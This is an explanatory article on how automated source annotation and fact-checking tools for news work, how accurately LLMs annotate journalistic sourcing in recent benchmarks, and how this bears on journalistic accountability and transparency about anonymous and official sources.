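# How automated fact-checking and source annotation of news affect journalistic accountability and transparency about sources

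## What are these tools, and what do accountability and transparency mean here?

Automated source annotation uses software to record whom a reporter quoted or paraphrased in a news story, how the story describes those people, and what reason it gives for including them. Automated fact-checking uses software to pick out claims, look for evidence and judge whether the evidence supports them. People did both jobs by hand long before software could, and many still do. The newer tools mostly rely on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can follow written instructions.

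Supporters hope that such tools will make journalism more accountable and more open about its sources. Accountability can mean that reporters answer to their readers, or that they try to make mayors and companies answer for what they do. A tool that helps with one may hinder the other.

### Sources and attribution

Reporters do not witness most of the events they cover, so they depend on people who were there or on documents written afterwards. Vincent's *Teaching Media Sourcing Literacy Through Annotations*, a guide published in July 2025 by Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, defines a source as a person, organisation, document or other news article from which a journalist takes claims, experiences, expertise or data. Attribution is the wording that tells the reader about the source. It is usually a verb and a name ("the mayor said") or a phrase such as "according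 to court records", though online it may be only a link. Vincent calls a statement "sourced" if the reporter could not have written it without drawing on a source. This includes paraphrases as well as quotations, and even a brief statement that a senator criticised a bill.

A source is primary if the reporter dealt with the person directly, including at a press conference, and secondary if the reporter took the person's words from another article, a social media post or a speech. Readers have some reason to care about the distinction, because a reporter can ask follow-up questions only of a primary source.

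Stories also give reasons for including a source, and the source's title is only one of them. *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026) gives an example from a report on a Florida law that affects transgender people. One source, Quinn Diaz, has the title of public policy associate at the advocacy group Equality Florida, which tells readers whom Diaz speaks for. The story adds that Diaz is transgender and lost the "X" gender marker on a Massachusetts driver's licence when transferring the licence to Florida. This additional text is the source justification, and it tells readers how Diaz came to know about the problem.

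It matters why a story leaves out a source's name. An anonymous source is a person whose identity the reporter knows and has agreed to withhold, typically because the person might lose a job or face retaliation. Unnamed sources, such as protesters outside a courthouse or several residents at a meeting, also appear without names, but the reporter has made no such agreement with them. Vincent's guide has a category for unnamed groups but not for unnamed individuals. By February 2026, Vincent and colleagues had added one for individuals.

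These categories are less clear-cut than their definitions suggest. When a story quotes "a spokesperson" for a named company, Vincent counts the company as the source and does not count the spokesperson as anonymous. When someone inside an organisation leaks emails to a reporter, the source is the person who leaked them, although Vincent also allows the emails themselves to count once the reporter has authenticated them. A newspaper that does a lot of investigative work could appear to rely heavily or lightly on anonymous sources, depending on which of these rules is used.

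### Annotating, fact-checking and rating

Suppose a story contains the line "Crime fell by a fifth last year, the mayor said." Annotating it means copying the statement into a spreadsheet and entering the mayor's name, her title, the type of source (a named person) and any justification. The entry is correct if the story attributes the claim to her, even if crime in fact rose. Fact-checking the line means comparing the claim with police figures. A careful checker might also verify that she said it, which needs separate evidence, such as a recording. Rating a story means turning these kinds of findings into a verdict, perhaps a score or a label, on the story, its reporter or the whole outlet.

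People probably confuse these tasks partly because one can ask an LLM to do all of them in a single prompt. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Researchers score an annotation tool against annotations by trained people, which they call the "ground truth", but a tool can match these perfectly on a story in which every quoted claim is false. A clean fact-check also doesn't establish that a story is well sourced, since the story can be entirely true and still rest on one official with a stake in it whom the reporter never pressed.

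Rating a story requires an ethical judgement about journalism, which the other tasks mostly avoid, even if readers see only a number. Two annotators who disagree about a sentence can check the story, and police figures can in principle settle what happened to crime. No similar evidence can settle how many points a story should lose for using an anonymous source, so somebody has to decide.

### Answering to the public and holding power to account

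Journalists use "accountability" for two duties. They answer to the public for their own work, which means correcting errors, explaining decisions and showing where information came from. They also act as watchdogs, trying to make powerful people answer for what they do. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (2026) combines the two in one sentence that calls for journalists to share their methods openly and hold the government accountable.

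Both duties also appear in the voluntary Code of Ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association whose code has circulated since 1926. Under the code's four principles, journalists should report the truth, limit the harm they do, stay independent, and be open and answerable about their own work. The last principle covers the press's duty to answer to its public. SPJ states the watchdog duty under the heading "Seek Truth and Report It", asking journalists to be "vigilant and courageous about holding those with power accountable" (*Code*, 2024, a web edition of the wording adopted in 2014).

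Most of the time the duties support each other, because a newspaper that shows its evidence is harder for a mayor to dismiss. But they can conflict over sources. For example, a local paper might be about to report, based on what two unnamed nurses said, that a hospital concealed a run of infections. An annotation tool shows the editor that the story gives no reason for withholding the names. She adds that the nurses work on the affected wards and that the hospital dismissed a colleague who complained. Readers can now judge the sourcing better, and nobody is worse off as long as the new detail does not identify the nurses.

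Suppose a rating company runs the same tool and deducts points for every anonymous source. Even with correct annotations, the infections story scores below a rival paper's story that repeats the hospital's denial and names the spokeswoman. If readers or advertisers take the score seriously, the paper has a reason to drop the next story of this kind, which would leave the hospital under less scrutiny.

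### What journalists owe readers, and what they owe sources

Readers need to know about sources because sources have interests. A developer's praise for a rezoning plan should be weighed differently from a neighbour's, and readers can allow for the speaker's interests only if they know who is speaking. Under SPJ's 2014 code, the public is entitled to "as much information as possible to judge the reliability ...".

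In that wording, SPJ asked journalists to grant anonymity only to sources who may face danger, retribution or other harm and who have information that the reporter cannot get elsewhere. It also asked them to consider the source's motives before promising anything, and to explain why they had granted anonymity. In its guidance on whistleblowers, *The Whistleblower Project*, SPJ insists that journalists keep the promise once they have made it.

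Protecting sources is partly a matter of fairness to them and partly in the public's interest. A nurse who expects to lose her job for talking about infections will not speak without a promise of anonymity, and readers then learn nothing about them. In an older position paper on anonymity, SPJ grants that anonymous sources are sometimes the only way into a big story, but warns that they are sometimes the road to an "ethical swamp". Anonymity can also shelter the powerful. In one example from the paper, a New York Times columnist argued with three White House aides about an article and, in a later column, referred to President Obama as one of four senior members of the administration. A simple count of anonymous sources would not distinguish the nurse from the president.

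SPJ has since revised the code for the first time in 12 years. Its members approved the new version in October 2026 with 93% in favour, and the revision addresses source transparency among other subjects, according to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The drafting committee heard arguments for and against greater openness. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Should Current Events Affect America's Most Influential Journalism Ethics Code?* (2026) reports that respondents to SPJ's public survey wanted more openness about editorial decisions, particularly about the use of anonymous sources. But the Initiative had also warned in January that sources face increasingly grave risks when they speak to reporters, above all in immigration reporting.

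These demands can be partly reconciled, because transparency is a matter of degree and a name is only one part of it. A reporter can withhold a name and still explain how the source knows, what the source stands to gain, and whether documents support the account. But each of these details may also help an employer identify the source. How much to disclose depends on the case, and SPJ does not try to settle it in a one-page code. On its comment form for the draft, SPJ gave the possible harms of granting anonymity as an example of a question for longer explanatory guidance online.

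This limits what software can check. A tool can detect whether a story explains its use of an anonymous source, but not whether the source deserved anonymity, because that depends on facts the reporter knows and has properly left out.

### The reliance on officials

Researchers were counting news sources by hand half a century ago, and their results partly explain the interest in counting them by machine. Leon Sigal, in *Reporters and Officials* (1973), examined front-page stories in the New York Times and the Washington Post and found that American and foreign government officials made up about three quarters of the sources. Herbert Gans spent long periods inside television and magazine newsrooms for *Deciding What's News* (1979). He concluded that journalists favour sources who have power and can readily supply suitable information, and that sources lead the relationship more often than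 journalists do. Mark Fishman, in *Manufacturing the News* (1980), traced this preference to the reporter's beat. Reporters who regularly visit the police station, the courts and city hall come to see events much as those offices record them.

Fishman called the outcome a "normative order of authorized knowers". Vincent and colleagues explain that people with social and political power get to describe how things are, while everyday people appear as witnesses to what they saw or went through. The studies are old and American, so Sigal's proportion should not be applied to the present without a new count. The complaint has lasted, though. In its 2026 draft, the SPJ committee replaced "Give voice to the voiceless" with "Counter the unfair marginalization of those with less power." Committee member Eric Deggans explained to Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics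 code*, that such groups do have a voice, but mainstream outlets too often ignore it.

This complicates the case for transparency. Officials can often speak on the record because speaking to the press is part of their job, and they have titles. A tool that rewards names and titles will therefore tend to reward reliance on officials, unless its designers guard against this.

### Who uses the tools

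Newsrooms use annotation for source audits, which count the people quoted across many stories by role, gender, place or another characteristic. An editor who relies on software for this is still responsible for what the paper prints. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) reports that the SPJ committee wrote in its draft code that journalists are responsible for their work whatever technology they use, and that it left out the term "AI" so the code would not date too quickly.

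These tools appeal to researchers because they can annotate far more stories than people can. In Vincent's teaching plan, a student annotates two or three stories a week, while a major news cycle can produce thousands. If a tool were accurate enough, researchers could use it to compare sourcing across outlets, topics and periods.

News distributors are the companies that run aggregators, social media feeds, search engines and AI answer systems. They currently do little to tell readers what kinds of source a story relies on. Vincent and colleagues suggest that distributors could use annotations to promote stories that draw on a wider range of people, which readers might otherwise miss among the rest of the coverage.

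People who object to coverage use these tools to look for weaknesses in somebody else's reporting. Some are the subjects of critical stories, and a company called Objection offers to score reporters' work from outside the newsroom. Like researchers and distributors, they can see only the published text. The editor of the infections story can ask her reporter who the two nurses are and how they know, but people outside the newsroom know them only as two anonymous sources.

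## How does software identify who is quoted and how they are described?

Software that annotates sources usually has only the text of a story to work with. Suppose a small-town newspaper, the Courier, publishes this invented story:

> Millbrook's tap water is safe to drink, the town's mayor, Ellen Ortiz, said on Tuesday. The brown water that some households saw in March came from a broken valve. Dana Reyes, a Mill Street resident who has bought bottled water since her son developed a rash, said nobody from the town had tested her tap. An employee of the water department, who asked for anonymity for fear of dismissal, said managers had known about high lead readings since January. "Please hold off on telling residents," the department's director, Paul Hahn, wrote in a February email that the employee gave the Courier.

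The story's three sources are the mayor, Reyes and the employee, who also handed over the email. Paul Hahn wrote the email but gave the Courier nothing, so he is not a source under the Santa Clara rules. But only his words appear in quotation marks, so older software would probably list only him.

### Quotation marks, names and pronouns

Older tools look for quotation marks and then for the person who said the quoted words. *DIANES* (Shang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes one such tool from Santa Clara University. Reporters can use it to check the range of people they quote while drafting in WordPress, a common publishing system. The tool works in stages and relies on Stanford CoreNLP, a library of language-processing programs.

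The program first strips out formatting, splits the text into sentences and words, and labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. It then uses a trained model to find the names of people and organisations, and a file of patterns to recognise titles such as "mayor". Next, a parser works out the grammar of each sentence, which helps connect people with their titles and what they said. The program must also identify which words refer to the same person, a step called coreference resolution. If one sentence names Anne and the next quotes "she", this step attributes the quotation to Anne.

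Any of these stages can go wrong, so Shang and colleagues added their own rules. When a closing quotation mark is missing, CoreNLP treats everything up to the next quotation mark as speech, so DIANES handles quotations of more than 100 words separately. It drops quotations of fewer than five words, which are often book titles or slogans. If a story gives someone two titles, DIANES keeps the first one it detects.

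DIANES also guesses each speaker's gender and race from the name alone. The story may contain no evidence for these guesses, so they are a different kind of data from a title that the reporter wrote down. In a test on US census data, the race model chose correctly among six categories for 81% of names, but Shang and colleagues acknowledge that it did noticeably worse on some minority groups, which are often the most important to count correctly in an audit.

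In 20 news articles about homelessness, DIANES identified speakers with 92% accuracy and their titles with 80%. These figures do not cover statements outside quotation marks. DIANES would probably return only one row from the Courier story, for Paul Hahn, director, because the reporter paraphrased the mayor, Reyes and the employee.

Software also has trouble identifying sources that are documents or groups. "Court records show" contains no quotation marks and no person's name. "Several residents said" has a verb of speaking but no name, so a program that looks for named speakers won't list the residents.

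### Finding paraphrases

A tool that looks only for quotation marks misses much of what news articles report sources as saying. In *Automatically Detecting and Attributing Indirect Quotations*, Pareti, O'Keefe and colleagues (2013) found that direct quotations made up about 30% of all quotations in a collection of Wall Street Journal articles and 52% in one from the Sydney Morning Herald. The rest were paraphrases or mixtures of paraphrase and quoted words.

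To find these, Pareti and colleagues divided each attribution into a source, a cue and the content. In the Courier's sentence, Dana Reyes is the source, "said" is the cue, and the content is that nobody had tested her tap. The cue is nearly always a verb, but a fixed list of verbs does not work very well. The Wall Street Journal articles used 232 different verbs to introduce quotations, including "gripe", and 87 of them appeared only once. Many of these verbs also have uses unrelated to speech, such as "add" in "add salt to the soup".

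Marking every use of "say" found 44% of the verbs that introduced quotations in the test articles. Marking every verb on a list of 53 found 71%, but a quarter of the marked verbs were wrong. Pareti and colleagues instead trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort items from labelled examples. It compared each verb and the surrounding words with the most similar examples it had seen. It found 73% of the verbs that introduced quotations, and only about a tenth of the verbs it marked were wrong.

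A second model labelled every word in the article as the beginning of a quotation, the inside of one, or neither. It treated the article as a single sequence because quotations can run across sentences and paragraphs. A third step chose the speaker from the people and organisations mentioned nearby. Indirect quotations, which paraphrase the speaker, remained much harder to identify than direct ones, partly because no punctuation marks where they start and stop. On the F1 score, which combines the share of quotations found with the share of finds that are correct, the word-by-word model scored 92% to 94% for direct quotations and about 60% for indirect ones when the boundaries had to match exactly.

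BBC R&D's *Citron* (2021) builds on this work. It extracts direct, indirect and mixed quotations, attributes them to speakers and resolves pronouns. BBC R&D warns of a significant number of errors and omissions, and advises users to check the results against the original text. Citron should do better than DIANES on the Courier story, since the statements from the mayor, Reyes and the employee all come with the verb "said". It would probably still miss the sentence about the broken valve, which has no cue, and credit the email to Hahn.

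An audit also has to work out who the speakers are once software has found them. BBC News Labs' *Identifying the most-used contributors to news stories* (2021) describes a prototype that used Citron to list the people whom BBC stories quoted most, and emailed the list to editors. The prototype added one program to match different versions of a name and another to filter out people whom the story was about. It still treated "Sir Keir", "Sir Keir Starmer" and "Labour leader Sir Keir Starmer" as different people. It also listed "ministers", "the party" and "the trust" as contributors, which BBC News Labs called meaningless data. Ministers may well have made those statements, but the editors wanted a list of people, and the prototype didn't list groups separately. BBC News Labs then tried GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, and found that unreliable too.

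The Guardian narrowed the task by leaving out paraphrases when it worked with the news agency AFP to label sources, cues and content in more than 800 articles, as The Guardian's *Talking sense* explains. This makes the task simpler, but in the Courier story it would again leave only Hahn's email.

### Sources that nobody quotes

Reporters also get facts without quoting or paraphrasing anyone. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (Spangher, Peng and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts court filings, stock prices and reporters' own observations among the ways information enters a story. A story may say that several cities imposed curfews without naming a source, but a curfew order leaves a public record that a reporter can look up. If a story says that a party congress warmly applauded a speaker, somebody must have watched the event or a recording of it.

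Spangher and colleagues sorted these routes into 16 categories. An experienced journalist and an undergraduate whom the journalist had trained annotated 1,304 articles and found about 28,000 sentences with an identifiable source. Only 28% of these were direct quotations, close to the share in the Wall Street Journal articles. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the annotators scored above 0.8 on whether a sentence had a source and who that source was, but only 0.45 on the category of quotation or information.

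The software worked in two steps. One model processed the whole article and identified which sentences had a source. Then a version of GPT-3, which Spangher and colleagues had trained further on the annotated articles, received the article and one sentence at a time and generated the name of the source. They also trained it to answer that there was no source, so that it could correct sentences that the first model had wrongly marked as sourced. Together, the two models reached 83% accuracy across all sentences. Spangher and colleagues did not train either model to predict the 16 categories, so the 83% does not measure how well software could tell a court filing from a press report.

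Even on sentences already known to have a source, the best method using rules based on names and speaking verbs identified the right source about 53% of the time, compared with 91% for the trained GPT-3 model. A larger version of GPT-3, given only instructions or instructions and a few examples, was right about 60% of the time. In 2023, training a model on thousands of annotated sentences looked clearly better than prompting it. But the gap was partly due to the short prompts that models could handle at the time. The article took up so much of the prompt that Spangher and colleagues could include only isolated sentences as examples, although the task often depends on the rest of the story.

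### Giving a model written definitions

With later LLMs, a researcher can put several pages of definitions and a whole article into one prompt and ask for a table. Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025) took this approach at Santa Clara University in *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*. They wrote the definitions in plain English, as if for a high school student, and revised the prompt up to version 40.

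For each sourced statement, the model copies the exact text and records the type of source, the name, the title and the source justification. The current version of the scheme has six source types: named person, named organisation, document, anonymous source, unnamed person and unnamed group of people.

A sentence can contain information from a source without a verb such as "said". Reporters often attribute the first sentence of a paragraph and then continue with information from the same source, and Vincent and colleagues tell the model to include those later sentences. They tell it to leave out whatever the reporter witnessed, which Spangher and colleagues would have included. They also exclude lines such as "did not return calls", because these describe an attempt to reach someone and contain nothing from that person.

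A title is a formal position of power, authority or expertise. "Mayor", "professor", "spokesperson" and "leader" count as titles, but "activist", "eyewitness", "student" and "coal miner" do not. The distinction lets researchers count how often a newspaper quotes people without official standing, but it does not count a miner's knowledge of mining as expertise.

The source justification explains why a source is in the story. It may be a few words or a full paragraph, and it can appear anywhere in the article. For example, the person might have witnessed an event, sponsored a bill or once lived on the street. The justification may include a title, but an employer's name alone is not enough. Neither is "said by email", which only describes how the reporter got the words.

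In one example from 2025, a story about crowds at San Francisco's airport quoted Katelin Tharp, a student whom an airline had removed from an overbooked flight. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro included the lost seat in its justification for quoting her. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded only that she lived in the Bay Area and was starting her fifth year at university, which doesn't explain why a reporter would interview her about air travel.

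The wording and order of the instructions affected the results. When Vincent and colleagues asked for every type of source at once, the models left out many statements, often unpredictably. Asking for one type at a time, starting with anonymous sources, the hardest, gave fuller results. With early versions of the prompt, every model they tried also made the Hahn mistake, attributing the statement to someone named in a document that an anonymous person had leaked. Adding examples and searching for documents later in the sequence helped. The 2026 prompt drops the separate passes and has the model go through the article line by line, finding each sourced statement before filling in the other columns.

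Longer definitions can also introduce conflicting rules. The 2026 definitions instruct the model to copy a statement with several sources once for each source, and give an example with two named officials and some unnamed restaurant representatives. But the step-by-step instructions forbid copies of one statement with different types of source, so it may be impossible to follow both rules.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University is developing a simpler scheme for Unheard, a project that began with coverage of the war in Afghanistan. In its first prompt, published in CJR's *Unheard*, the center asks ChatGPT for three columns: the speaker, the quotation, and whether it is direct or paraphrased. If the story doesn't name the speaker, ChatGPT should give a title or group, such as "military officials". ChatGPT tended to miss long, convoluted statements and those from documents,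 organisations or unknown sources. For example, it missed an announcement by Kabul television that a former governor was taking over another province.

For the next version, the Tow Center added worked examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. According to CJR's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits*, this was the most effective change the center tried. In one example, Adam B says "I really like this weather" and later adds that he felt the wind was "pleasant". The example's answer marks the first statement as direct and the second as paraphrased, because the second quotes only one word. Pareti and colleagues would call the second statement mixed, and DIANES would discard it as too short.

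The Tow Center's prompt would probably list Paul Hahn as a speaker. That may be right for Unheard, which is meant to show whose voices appear in the news, since Hahn's does. The Santa Clara scheme is meant to identify whom the reporter relied on, which in this case is the employee. Researchers who compare counts from the two projects would need to allow for this difference.

LLMs can also invent text. CJR suggests using a short program to check that every extracted passage appears word for word in the article. This would catch invented quotations, but not real ones attributed to the wrong speaker or statements the model missed. Results can also vary between runs on the same article. Vincent and colleagues used the setting that makes output most predictable, but some statements and justifications still appeared in one run and not in another, so an editor who runs the tool only once may miss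 some of them. The researchers aimed for five runs per article and averaged the scores.

Trained models are still useful because LLMs are slower and more expensive. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) presents a model that attributes quotations in novels with 94.5% accuracy and runs more than 1,000 times faster than LLM methods. That speed would matter for a newspaper archive with millions of articles. But novels do not rely on leaked emails or unnamed officials, so the model's accuracy may not carry over to news.

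### The Courier story as a table

A person or an LLM might annotate the Courier story this way under the 2026 Santa Clara rules. A dagger marks each cell on which annotators could reasonably disagree.

| Sourced statement | Type of source | Name | Title | Source justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millbrook's tap water is safe to drink, the town's mayor, Ellen Ortiz, said on Tuesday. The brown water that some households saw in March came from a broken valve.† | Named person | Ellen Ortiz | the town's mayor | None |
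| Dana Reyes, a Mill Street resident who has bought bottled water since her son developed a rash, said nobody from the town had tested her tap. | Named person | Dana Reyes | None | a Mill Street resident who has bought bottled water since her son developed a rash† |
| An employee of the water department, who asked for anonymity for fear of dismissal, said managers had known about high lead readings since January. | Anonymous source | None | None | An employee of the water department, who asked for anonymity for fear of dismissal† |
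| "Please hold off on telling residents," the department's director, Paul Hahn, wrote in a February email that the employee gave the Courier. | Anonymous source† | None† | None | wrote in a February email that the employee gave the Courier† |

The first row includes the sentence about the valve because it follows the mayor's statement in the same paragraph. But the reporter may have learned about the valve from a repair log, or seen it. Whether the sentence is attributed to the mayor affects who has to answer for the claim if it is false. If it is hers, the Courier reported her explanation, but otherwise the paper itself told readers that a valve was to blame.

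In the second row, an annotator has to decide how much of Reyes's story explains why she was included. Human annotators sometimes decide this differently. In an article about a Vermont bill against hair discrimination, Aaliyah Wilburn described a girl at school grabbing her hair. The 2025 human annotation listed her justification as being a senior at her high school. For the same statement, the 2026 benchmark listed that she had moved to Vermont two years earlier and faced more hair discrimination there than ever before. Both justifications come from the article, but the second gives readers a much better reason to listen to her. Both versions listed "leader" of a student network as her title, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 left the title blank and put those words under justification.

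The employee's row mixes two kinds of explanation. Working in the water department explains how the employee could know about the lead readings, while the fear of dismissal explains why the Courier withheld the name. The scheme has one column for both, but its definition covers only why the source is in the story, so a strict annotator might end the entry at "department". An editor therefore can't assume that a filled cell explains why a source is anonymous. All 17 statements from anonymous sources in the 2026 dataset have a justification, but one of the models' 2025 annotations fills the column with just "three people who were on the call", which explains how the sources knew but not why they needed anonymity.

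The email is the hardest row to annotate. The source is the employee who leaked it, but the email itself could count instead if the Courier has authenticated it, which is unclear from the story. An annotator who chooses "document" must also enter a name. The instructions specify the document's publisher or author in one place, which would put Hahn back in the table, and the document's name in another, but this email has no name. The justification is also hard to annotate, because "said by email" does not count as one, but Vincent and colleagues do count a reporter's account of how the paper obtained an internal email.

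These choices affect the totals in an audit. The table lists two of its four statements under anonymous sources, although both came from one employee. Since the name is blank in both rows, a program that counts rows can't determine whether they refer to one person or two. Paragraph breaks also affect the totals, because the Santa Clara rules treat consecutive statements from one source in the same paragraph as a single entry. If the Courier had combined its last two paragraphs, the anonymous share would have fallen from a half to a third without any change in the reporting.

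## How accurate is it, and whose words does it miss?

An annotation tool can go wrong in two ways. It can list a statement that did not come from a source, or leave out one that did. Researchers measure these errors with precision and recall, and often combine the two in an F1 score:

- Precision = correct items in the tool's list ÷ all items in the tool's list
- Recall = correct items in the tool's list ÷ all items really in the story
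- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a story contains 20 sourced statements, and a tool lists 16 statements, 14 of them correctly. Its precision is 14/16, or 87.5%, and its recall is 14/20, or 70%. Its F1 score is about 78%, slightly below the ordinary average of the two, because the formula gives more weight to the lower figure. A program that copied out every sentence would have perfect recall, but if only half the sentences came from sources, its precision would be 50% and its F1 score 67%.

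An editor auditing her paper's sources can catch a false entry by checking it against the story. Missing entries are much harder to catch because she would have to annotate the whole story herself, which is the work she wanted the tool to do.

### The Santa Clara benchmark

The most detailed test so far is a benchmark that Vincent and colleagues published in February 2026. They asked 13 LLMs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to annotate 43 news articles with the five-element scheme: sourced statement, type of source, name, title and justification. The articles came from 22 outlets, and 27 of the articles were from local or regional outlets such as The Oaklandside and VTDigger. Nearly all the outlets had won awards, so their attribution may be clearer than average. Each model annotated each article at least three times, and the published scores are averages.

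Students supplied the ground truth by annotating the 43 articles, which gave 645 sourced statements. They had first annotated practice articles and discussed them as a group to clear up misunderstandings. To check that the results did not depend on who did the work, two students independently annotated the same six articles, which contained 100 statements in total. Vincent and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.88 for justifications to 0.98 for names.

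These figures are high, but the check was somewhat lenient. Two justifications counted as the same if a program that compares meanings rated their similarity at 0.55 or more, where 1 means identical, so the students could pick different passages about the same person and still be counted as agreeing. The check also covered less than a sixth of the dataset.

The table gives the scores of seven of the 13 models, rounded to whole percentages.

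| Model | Statements found | Type | Name | Title | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 89% | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 88% | 83% | 83% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 91% | 87% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 91% | 85% | 86% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 90% | 85% | 87% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 92% | 88% | 87% | 49% |

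Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at finding sourced statements, with 83.66%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was worst. Vincent and colleagues suggest 80% as a rough minimum for practical use, which only Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached. Small differences in rank mean little, because these scores varied a lot from story to story, with standard deviations of 9 to 17 percentage points. Across all 13 models, scores for the type of source ran from 88% to 93%, and those for names and titles from 80% to 90%. The models did much worse on justifications, where the best score was 56.17%, from Claude Sonnet 4.

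Vincent and colleagues call all of these scores "accuracy" in their 2025 benchmark, but the scores measure different things. According to their published formulas, the score for statements is recall, the share of ground-truth statements that a model found. They give no score for precision, so a program that copied out every sentence would come close to 100%, and a newsroom can't tell from the table how many false entries to expect.

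The other four scores cover only the statements that a model found, which favours models that find only the easy ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the fewest statements but had some of the best scores for types, names and titles. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most and had the lowest scores for names and titles. Multiplying the share of statements a model found by one of its other scores gives a rough measure of its performance across all statements. Claude Sonnet 4 found about 77% of the statements and gave a matching justification for 56% of those, or about 43% of all statements.

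Blank cells make the justification score even harder to interpret. Only 47% of the statements in the dataset have a title, so under the published formula a model could score 80% on titles only if correctly blank cells counted as matches. If they also count for justifications, a program that always left that column blank would score about 50%, because about half of the statements have no justification. Only two of the 13 models scored higher.

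The scores also depend on the prompt, the articles and the human annotations. Gemini 1.5 Pro's justification score rose from 37% in the 2025 test to 50% in the 2026 test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 36% to 49%, although only the test had changed. One problem in the 2025 test, which had 34 articles, was that models put titles in the justification column. When Vincent and colleagues combined the title and justification columns before scoring them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 36% to 51%.

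### Whose statements the models missed

The benchmark has one recall figure for each model, with no separate figures for officials, residents or documents. Vincent and colleagues have published the articles, the students' annotations and the models' output, so anyone could calculate the separate figures. For now, the evidence about whose words the models miss comes mostly from the researchers' examples.

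The models easily identified quotations introduced by "said" and statistics attributed to a named organisation with "according to", but they were less reliable with paraphrases from unnamed people. In an article about voting rights for people with felony convictions, several people said that their arrests had confused them because they had been able to register to vote. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all missed this sentence, even though it contains the verb "said". When a model misses a statement, the audit also omits the speaker's type, title and justification.

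Less common attribution verbs may also cause errors. In the same article, a member of the University of Nebraska's Board of Regents "stressed" that she was speaking for herself, not the university. Two of the three models missed the sentence, and GPT-4.1 listed a different one about her. She is named and holds an official position, so the errors do not affect only unnamed sources or people without official roles.

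Older tools had similar difficulties. *NewsQuote* (2023) reports that a rule-based program that could extract only direct quotations detected quotations in 337 of 2,225 test samples. A trained model did best on direct quotations, less well on indirect ones and worst on mixtures of the two. In the Santa Clara articles, 57% of the sourced statements contain no direct quotation, so a tool that handles paraphrase poorly would have trouble with more than half of them.

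The test left out some attributions. Online stories often credit a document only by linking to it, and Vincent and colleagues have not yet extended their definitions to such links. They also excluded video, audio, and news in other languages.

Even when a model finds a statement, it may miss why the reporter included the speaker. The models did well when the reason was in the same sentence, such as when a story described the Sentencing Project as an organisation that studies voting restrictions and campaigns against them. They did worse when the reason was a personal experience described elsewhere in the story.

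The voting-rights article, for example, quotes a man named King. The justification in the students' annotation is that the 2024 presidential election would be his first chance to vote, unless a bill to end a two-year wait passed first. GPT-4.1 instead listed his job at the Nebraska AIDS Project and his release from probation in August. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled him a former felon with restored voting rights, and Llama 3.1 405B left the cell blank.

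Vincent and colleagues count all three answers as failures. This seems harsh for the first two, since a reader could well think that the end of his probation explains why a reporter would ask him about voting. Some of the low scores for justification probably arise because several passages would be reasonable choices. That inconsistency is still a problem for an editor who wants consistent data, but it is a different problem from when a model misses a person's experience entirely.

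The models were better at recognising when someone has no title. The article also quotes Steven Scott, who regained his voting rights after serving more than four years on assault and other charges. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all correctly left his title blank. An editor can therefore use a tool fairly reliably to identify sources who hold no office, but much less reliably to identify what those sources contribute instead.

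Models also had trouble recording how a reporter obtained a document. A New York Times article about OpenAI attributes a complaint by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to an email he wrote to colleagues, which the newspaper had seen. The prompt instructs models to record such an explanation as the justification, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all left the cell blank. In the Courier's story about the water supply, the same error would leave out the only words explaining how the paper got Paul Hahn's email.

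Such explanations matter most when a source is anonymous, but the benchmark hardly tests these cases, since only 17 of its 645 statements come from anonymous sources. A model could have labelled all 17 wrongly and lost only a few points on its score for identifying source types. Vincent and colleagues concluded in 2025 that LLMs can spot anonymous sources, but they based this on reading the output and gave no separate score for those sources.

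All 17 statements also have a justification. The dataset therefore contains no case in which a reporter withheld a name and told readers nothing about the person, so the benchmark cannot be used to test whether a tool would notice one. This is a serious gap, because many editors and critics would probably want a tool to find unexplained anonymity above all.

### Why the Tow Center's scores are higher

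The Tow Center got much better results in its tests for Unheard. The first test, which CJR described in 2025, used 20 articles from 2002 and 2003 about the war in Afghanistan, half from the New York Times and half from the Associated Press. The journalist Bette Dam and her team had labelled 251 quotations in the articles by hand. ChatGPT found 230 of them, a recall of about 92%.

In November 2025 CJR reported on a second test, with seven models and 20 articles. This time the center measured precision as well as recall. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared the best F1 score, 94%.

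Gemini 2.5 Pro was also run on the Santa Clara test, where it found 84% of the statements. That figure is recall and the 94% is an F1 score, but this doesn't explain the whole gap, because a tool with an F1 score of 94% must have a recall of at least 89%, even if its precision is perfect.

The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks and the articles. The Tow Center asks for quotations and paraphrases, with their speakers. The Santa Clara scheme also covers the unattributed sentences that follow an attribution, which are harder to spot. The Tow Center's articles all come from two large news organisations and concern one war, in which officials did much of the talking. In many of the Santa Clara articles, the speakers are students, residents or people who have been in prison.

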